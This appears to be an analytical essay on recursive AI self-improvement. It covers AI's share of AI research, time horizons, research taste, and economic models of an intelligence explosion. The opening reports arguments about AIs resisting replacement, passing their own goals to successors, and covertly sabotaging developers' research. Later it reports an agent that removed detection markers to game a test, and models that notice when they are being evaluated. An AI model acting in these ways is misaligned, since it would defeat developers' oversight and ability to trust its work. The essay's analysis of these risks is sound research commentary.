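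Salib's argument also assumes that the AI can keep its place by doing nothing, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If an AI expects to be gone soon whatever it does, staying as it is might be worth only 1 unit, and a one-in-thirty chance is then enough to make building its own successor worthwhile. Salib replies that AIs might also cooperate to hold back human research by planting bugs or spoiling data. He presents this as possible good news for people, but an AI that could secretly sabotage its developers' research would be a serious danger.

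Some improvements hardly raise the problem. Salib accepts that faster hardware carries little risk for the AI, but he thinks getting it could mean building a chip factory. An AI could instead find a more efficient way to run the same network without altering any of its connections, which would require no factory and leave its goals unchanged.

The study of replacement bias slightly supports the idea that continuity matters. Describing the successor as a competitor raised the bias by 5 percentage points. Describing it as a further-trained version of the present model lowered the bias by 8.7 points in a model that answers directly and by 16.5 in one that reasons first. The models could be reasoning about goals, or repeating how people tend to talk about rivals and their own future selves.

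Both arguments are about an AI that cares how things turn out long after its present task, and many systems may not. A model that wants only to complete the current request has no reason to start building a successor on its own or to refuse a request for one. Salib excludes such tool-like systems from his argument, but says that people who use them to improve AI may create a serious danger. He also concedes that an AI that cares a great deal about the future but not about itself might "gladly" accept replacement if it were sure that its successor shared its goals.

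People already ask AI systems to help build better ones, so the improvement loop doesn't depend on an AI that wants to improve itself. But a lasting goal would affect how a system did that work. If the system expected to be replaced and wanted its goal to outlast it, it would have a reason to help train its successor well, and to pass on its own goal instead of the one its developers intended.

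## The steps by which AI helps to build better AI

Suppose a research team suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text started with simple material and became harder. To turn this hunch into a better model, the team has to:

1. choose this question over the many others it could test
2. write code that sorts the text
3. run experiments on small models, which are cheap to train
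4. interpret the results and decide whether the gain would carry over to a large model
5. train a large model on the sorted text
6. evaluate the finished model
7. put it to work on the next round of research

AI now takes part in every step, but to very different degrees. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

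### What AI and people each do in one round

People still choose most of the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this measure understates how much the agents contribute to planning. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

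Writing code has changed the most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and, in about two hours, found the cause and confirmed a fix. Anthropic thinks this would normally take two or three days.

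People mostly review the code, and this could become the slowest step if AI writes code faster than they can read it. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change, and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind the company's past failures. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, thinks verification is the main remaining gap. He told Schlak (2026), in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that AI systems are not yet good enough at evaluating their own results, so improvement still depends on people.

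AI is also very good at running experiments once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Staff report that agents are very good at solving these problems. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

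Interpreting the results takes more judgement. Anthropic studied 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

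Models still can't solve some problems at this step, including the debugging tasks that GPT-6 failed, which take experienced researchers hours or days. These tasks involve finding out why an experiment gave a strange result. The cause could be a mistake in the code, a fault in the data or a wrong idea about how the model learns, and a program that runs without errors doesn't rule out any of these.

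Before a large training run, people decide whether the idea is worth the months of computing it may need. AI generates some of the training material by attempting problems in mathematics and programming. Agents also monitor the run for faults. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of such checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

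Evaluating a new model is harder to hand over to AI. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the best newer models were graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Existing tests are also becoming less trustworthy, because a model that can detect that its behaviour is being checked may behave better than usual. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment with 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake.

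The last step can be almost immediate, because a company can give its researchers a finished model as soon as it decides to, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

### Systems that run several steps alone

Researchers have also built systems that run part of this cycle without human intervention. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, was an early one that brought practical gains. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

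One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a *kernel* used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one common operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve made this one 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so AI had helped to build its own successor. But the gain was small, since it would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time.

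The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, rewrites its own code. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's older idea of a machine that would change its program only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct, so the newer system makes the change and tests whether it helped. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it rewrite its own program, and adds the new version to the archive if it still works. The test was SWE-bench, in which an agent gets a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the software project's own tests. Over 80 rounds, the score on a selection of these problems rose from 20% to 50%.

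For example, the agent improved its tools for reading and editing files and learned to compare several possible fixes. It did not change its underlying language model, so the gains came from using the same model better. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

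In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment on a program that trains a small language model. He had already tuned the program by hand. The agent made a change, trained the model for five minutes, and kept the change if the model's predictions had improved. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

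Anthropic's agents have worked on a less mechanical problem, which is how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The baseline was the weak model's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week. Claude agents that proposed hypotheses and shared their findings closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

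The most complete attempt at the whole process is a pipeline that Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. It generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the pipeline's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, and the accepted paper reported that its idea had not worked. Chan and colleagues call the work "an early proof of concept", which seems right. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to discuss, so a paper can pass without helping anybody build a better model.

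Schlak notes that no AI can yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself. All these systems except the paper-writing pipeline had a score that people had chosen and a computer could calculate.

### How long a task AI can complete

To compare models over several years, researchers need a measure that still works after models solve every problem in a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Length here means how long a skilled person would take, and the model may be much faster. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of hundred-hour tasks has a time horizon of ten hours.

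From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about 10-fold a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

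Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At the time, METR had few very long tasks, and for many of these it had guessed how long a person would take. The November update added much longer tasks, but some of the human times are still estimates because paying several experts to spend a week each on the same task is expensive.

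### Why a high score need not lead to more research

An AI with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on 27-hour tasks, so a company cannot rely on it to complete any given job of that length. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%.

Research tasks inside companies also seem harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50% success rate METR uses as its standard, but these tasks are roughly a tenth as long as the 27-hour ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at 80% success and finds a bigger difference. The lengths he infers from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times those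 Google measured. These ratios are rough because he estimated the benchmark figures from the models' general ability scores, but even a much smaller ratio would matter to anyone using time horizons to predict research output.

One reason for the difference is that a test task has to come with clear instructions and everything needed to do it, and a computer can usually check the answer. A task at work may depend on a conversation from last month or on a large body of code with its own conventions. The person who assigned it may not know what a good result looks like.

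METR measured part of this difference directly. It took code changes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench and showed them to people who maintain the software. They would have rejected about half. The tests check whether a bug is gone, while a maintainer also cares whether other people can understand the new code and build on it. (A human programmer would normally get comments and a chance to revise, which the agents did not, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only a little more work.)

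Over six months at OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An agent that needs one useful hint can still save a researcher most of a day, but the researcher has to be there to give it and know enough about the problem to notice that something has gone wrong.

Even perfect performance on one kind of task would speed up only that part of the research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort as AI takes over the rest. It reports that each researcher now runs more experiments, but its computing power has also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Some of the gain seems to reach the final product, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that recent progress at Anthropic has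 been roughly twice as fast as before.

### Choosing what to try

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. Taste matters more when experiments need a lot of computing, because a team with good taste learns more from the same amount. Two tests published in 2026 measure different parts of taste in AI.

Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step in research sessions that were about to go off course. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked moments when that choice was poor.

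*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers felt strongly about their preference. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

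With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, since coin flips would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The two tests differ in what the model sees and in what counts as a right answer. In Anthropic's test, the model could see the work already done, and the judge knew how the session had turned out. In TASTE, the model has to judge a whole project in advance, and the right answer is whichever project the researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the projects to compare the results. A model could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right, although a score near 50% looks more like no consistent view. Baig and colleagues also found signs that when two proposals addressed the same question, models paid too much attention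 to how closely each one answered it. On pairs that addressed different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

Current models seem to be better at choosing the next step, once they have a question and some results, than at judging which project is worth a team's time. Chan and colleagues cite a partial exception, work from 2025 in which AI predicted more accurately than people, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. The researchers could check those predictions because later experiments had settled which ideas were better.

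### Why optimization comes before direction

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and it works best when the score is hard to dispute and can be measured quickly with few resources. A program's running time meets these conditions. An agent that tests each change for five minutes can try 288 changes a day on one machine, and thousands on many machines. By contrast, a team that follows one research direction at a time gets two results a year if each direction takes six months to produce one. Even then, the team may not learn much, because a good idea can fail through bad execution and nobody knows what the alternative would have produced.

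Developers could instead try to train research taste on experts' opinions, but TASTE suggests that this is difficult. Before discussing the proposals, the safety researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is little better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for strongly held preferences. A model trained on the first set of opinions would mostly learn noise. Collecting better opinions takes hours of experts' time, so they will be far scarcer than test results from a computer.

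Optimization also has limits. The agent in Karpathy's experiment could find a better setting for almost anything in the training program, but it could not conclude that the program was training the wrong kind of model, because its only measure of success was how well that model predicted text. Yang similarly notes that people decide which part of the code current systems should improve. In Yang's view, a truly self-improving AI would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself.

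Anthropic doubts that weak research taste will hold AI back for long. It argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. *From AGI to ASI* likewise attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up. If people only set the direction, each could steer much more work than before. Anthropic adds that models may learn research taste just as they learned to explain jokes, which they once did badly.

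The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Past progress depended heavily on the kind of work that agents now do well, so AI could speed up research a great deal without good taste. But models have so far improved fastest where they could practise against a reliable score, and the TASTE results give little sign that judgement about whole projects is improving at the same pace. Poor taste also wastes more computing power when each experiment needs a large share of a company's chips. An agent can try 700 ideas and fail with 680 of them if each takes five minutes on a small model, but no company could afford that many failed training runs at full size.

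## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

When an agent finds 20 ways to train a model more efficiently, it uses up 20 of the easier ideas and leaves harder ones to find. Long before language models existed, economists studied whether a growing research workforce could keep up with increasingly hard problems. Most attempts to quantify an intelligence explosion use their equation.

### Jones's equation

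The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how productivity grows as researchers find new ideas. Applied to AI, it reads:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, so if A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. That leaves two exponents:

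- λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per month. In practice some of them will try the same idea or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by only 1.68.
- β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, the same team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage growth falls by 29% each time A doubles.

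Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed and β is 0.5. If the first doubling of A takes 6 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 12. Growth slows like this for any β above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that find such slowing in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and in software.

Algorithmic efficiency in AI has nevertheless grown fairly steadily for years, as far as anyone can measure. In Jones's equation, growth in the research workforce can explain this. If the workforce, L, grows by a constant percentage each year, efficiency, A, eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = λ/β. If r is 1.5, efficiency doubles one and a half times each time the workforce doubles.

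### When AI does the research

Human researchers don't become more numerous when an algorithm improves, but AI researchers can, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. Once AI does all the research, we can therefore replace L with C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers:

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Now hold C fixed, to see what better software can do alone. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, because each improvement adds research labour faster than it uses up ideas. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore that r exceeds 1. (Companies also buy more and better chips, partly with the money AI earns, and this can add to the feedback.)

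In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.5 by the first definition and 1.25 by Ord's.

Replacing L with C × A is exact if A measures how efficiently a company can *run* a system, since using less computing power per copy allows more copies. But the published estimates of r for AI use the efficiency of *training*, and better training gives a company smarter researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The model may undervalue gains in ability, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.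 It may also overvalue them, because a system that takes twice as much computing power to train may be only slightly better at research.

Ord says that a model in which the number of AI copies keeps growing describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to work on making AI smarter whenever that was more productive.

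### Two worked examples

Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.25, or 1.19, and the next doubling takes 0.84 times as long. If β is 1.0 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. In both cases, let the first doubling take 6 months:

| Doubling of A | Length if r = 1.5 | Ends in month | Length if r = 0.75 | Ends in month |
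|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 | 6 months | 6 |
| 5th | 3 months | 22 | 12 months | 44 |
| 9th | 1.5 months | 30 | 24 months | 119 |
| 13th | 0.75 months | 34 | 48 months | 270 |

With an r of 1.5, A has grown 10,000-fold after about 34 months, and progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The doublings keep getting shorter, so that A becomes infinite in the model before month 38. With an r of 0.75, progress slows but never stops. A takes more than 22 years to double 13 times, and the next doubling takes nearly five more years.

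The equation reaches infinity because it assumes that every improvement contributes to the research as soon as it is discovered. Suppose AI starts at the same pace, with an r of 1.5, but its improvements take effect only once every three months. In month 39, when the original model has already passed infinity, A is about 380 times its starting level. The pace increases tenfold only around month 50. Growth is still very fast, but it can't reach infinity by any date unless the time between updates shrinks towards zero, as Ord showed.

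The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the pace increases tenfold after 81 months instead of 34.

### How researchers estimate r

Since A eventually grows at r times the rate of research effort, the simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, checked this method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They used its published playing strength to work out how much less computing power each new version needed to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

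Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, they found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The shortcut implies that progress from automated chess programming would speed up, but the fuller analysis suggests that it would probably fade.

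The shortcut assumes that progress has already settled at the rate that growing effort can support. With an r of 0.83, effort growing by 23% a year supports efficiency growth of about 19% a year in the long run. On this reading, Stockfish was improving by 55% a year because it still had plenty of easy gains left, including a sudden jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

Erdil and colleagues had 255 data points for Stockfish, and even good records can leave the exponents λ and β unclear. In American data from 1948 to 2014, research effort and productivity rise together so closely that the 67 years are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three unrelated years would be. Their ratio is easier to estimate, at about 0.25. But the data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

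For AI, researchers usually have even less data, with only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study AI policy, compared such rates with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r was probably above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models ran from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extended below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4.

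A count of papers can miss much of the relevant work. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which let information skip over parts of a network, and this idea owes much to computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the effort that produced it, but adding all vision papers would include a lot of work unrelated to language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold. If about two thirds of research spending goes to computing, total research inputs grew 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Comparing the growth in efficiency with the growth in inputs on a logarithmic scale gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold.

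This measure leaves out the university research that OpenAI also uses, where inputs have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the measured growth of inputs and so raise the estimate of r. Chan and colleagues identify an error in the other direction. All these data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, and some algorithms that look like pure software advances work well only in very large training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such advances would help less, and the true r would be lower than the estimates.

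The estimates in the 1.2 to 1.9 range also assume that research depends only on labour. Experiments need chips too, and Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1.

Even with perfect data, the equation might not apply. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands, and nobody has observed what happens then. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, which implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

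So r for AI is probably close to 1, and the evidence can't reliably show whether it is above or below. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is a good reason to take acceleration seriously. But an error in measuring the growth of research inputs that would be minor for most purposes is enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

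Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Across the three fields, their estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling of A takes 0.76 times as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, one estimate of the current doubling time for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

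The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on poorly known numbers. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work and also made one another more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more trustworthy than either one alone. A trustworthy ratio would be enough to determine whether growth accelerates, but the timing depends on the difference between the exponents.

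If we keep the same r and set λ to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, it takes 44 months. The timing also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Another common estimate is that efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles about every 7.6 months. At that rate, the tenfold pace arrives after 29 months instead of 17 with Chan and colleagues' own exponents, and after more than six years instead of 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

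The calculation starts from today's pace, which makes the calculated progress too slow. Full automation would suddenly give a company the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, by Chan and colleagues' own estimate. Progress would probably jump at first, even if r were below 1 and the pace declined afterwards.

### When AI does only part of the research

AI hasn't yet taken over all of the research, so the condition on r doesn't tell us whether progress is accelerating now. Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to cover partial automation by following an improvement around the loop:

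1. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable.
2. More capable AI increases research effort, which is the combined contribution of people, AI and experiments.
3. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency again.

Each step has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the result changes when the input changes by 1%. The elasticity of the third step, once progress has settled, is r. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the return on one trip around the loop. If the product is above 1, an improvement leads to a larger one, and the acceleration sustains itself.

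Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time the computing power used for training grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or by about 4.5 points each time it doubles. Raising the score by one point therefore takes roughly 1/6.5, or 15%, more computing power.

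They then assume that better algorithms are interchangeable with more chips, so 15% more algorithmic efficiency also adds one point. They also assume that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Under these assumptions, a company needs 15% more research effort to gain one point, and the loop can sustain itself only if that point then increases research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

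Nobody has measured this return directly, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, a fourfold increase over 16 points would be about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

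On these figures, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56%, that gain leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So even a loop below the threshold can more than double the progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips. But if the company stopped adding either, progress would gradually slow.

### How much the 9% and the 15% could change

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey of technical workers, the reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. The 9% also combines figures for two different models, since the fourfold figure came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the score difference for Opus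 4.8.

Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, making it four times as productive multiplies research effort by about 1.6, which is 3% per point.

The 15% threshold could be wrong too. Estimates of annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold, depending partly on whether they include improvements made after a model's initial training. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still only triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. That is below 9%, so the same productivity evidence would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. But if some new algorithms work well only with more chips, 15% more efficiency would add less than a point when chips are fixed, and the threshold would be higher.

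These calculations are most useful for showing what companies would need to measure. They are weak evidence about whether the loop is above or below the threshold, although the lower productivity figures make it more likely that it was below for most of the period.

An average over 16 points also hides changes along the way, and the later points probably mattered more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of the older models was much use to a researcher. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but the return over the last four would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

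Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return another way, by looking at how companies spend their research money. They multiply two quantities. The first is the percentage increase in copies of an AI researcher that would be worth as much as a one-point gain in ability. Work from 2023 suggests roughly 15% to 30%, though it is out of date. The second is the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If a company spends its money where it does the most good, this share indicates how much the research depends on them.

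The return reaches 15% per point when about half of the research budget goes on running AI, using the higher figure of 30%, or when the entire budget does, using the lower figure. No company publishes this share, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that part started out very small, it could still be far short of half.

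### Why an acceleration could be temporary

Even if the product of the elasticities passes 1, it may not stay above 1. AI helps much more with some parts of research than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, engineering can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Agents might find that improvement within days and then have nothing left to gain there. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve, but ideas for improving them may also be the hardest to test.

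A lasting acceleration could also be limited to the abilities that AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Progress elsewhere could remain slow until researchers found a way to extend the gains, perhaps because a narrow system had discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

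METR measured how quickly an agent ran out of improvements on one task, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements for much less, but its returns then fell much faster than those of human researchers, and its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If this is typical, a company can't get much more research by running its present agents for longer, and would need more capable ones. The agent's results come from a single run, so they don't show how far other agents, or newer models, would get before levelling off.

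## What could slow each round of improvement

A more capable agent might find the improvements that the NanoGPT agent missed. It would still need chips to test them on, data to learn from and time to train a successor. Jones's equation omits these needs, along with any research task that AI can't do, so a loop with an r above 1 could still fail to speed up.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

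If a company's research workforce grew tenfold but its stock of chips stayed the same, the extra researchers might design better experiments and learn more from each one, or they might mostly wait to use the chips. Economists call labour and compute *substitutes* if better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and *complements* if it can't.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will use about σ% more compute per researcher. A σ above 1 means substitutes, and a σ below 1 means complements. The standard formula assumes that σ is constant:

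research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K and L both start at 1, so does research effort. Ten times the labour raises it to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero but 0.5/K stays at 0.5, so research effort can never exceed 2.

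The ceiling depends heavily on σ:

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 17 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | No limit |

So a σ just below 1 would rule out endless acceleration with a fixed supply of chips, but it would still allow a large speed-up. A company that did 17 times as much research could well make years of progress in months.

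In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ affects a loop in which AI does all the research. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans would be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

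To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. In the simpler of two analyses, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. That gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

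This analysis treats an operation on a chip as equally useful every year. But the leading models kept growing, and a company may have to test its ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with a count of full-sized experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. A better algorithm doesn't raise this count, because it makes experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion. The price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

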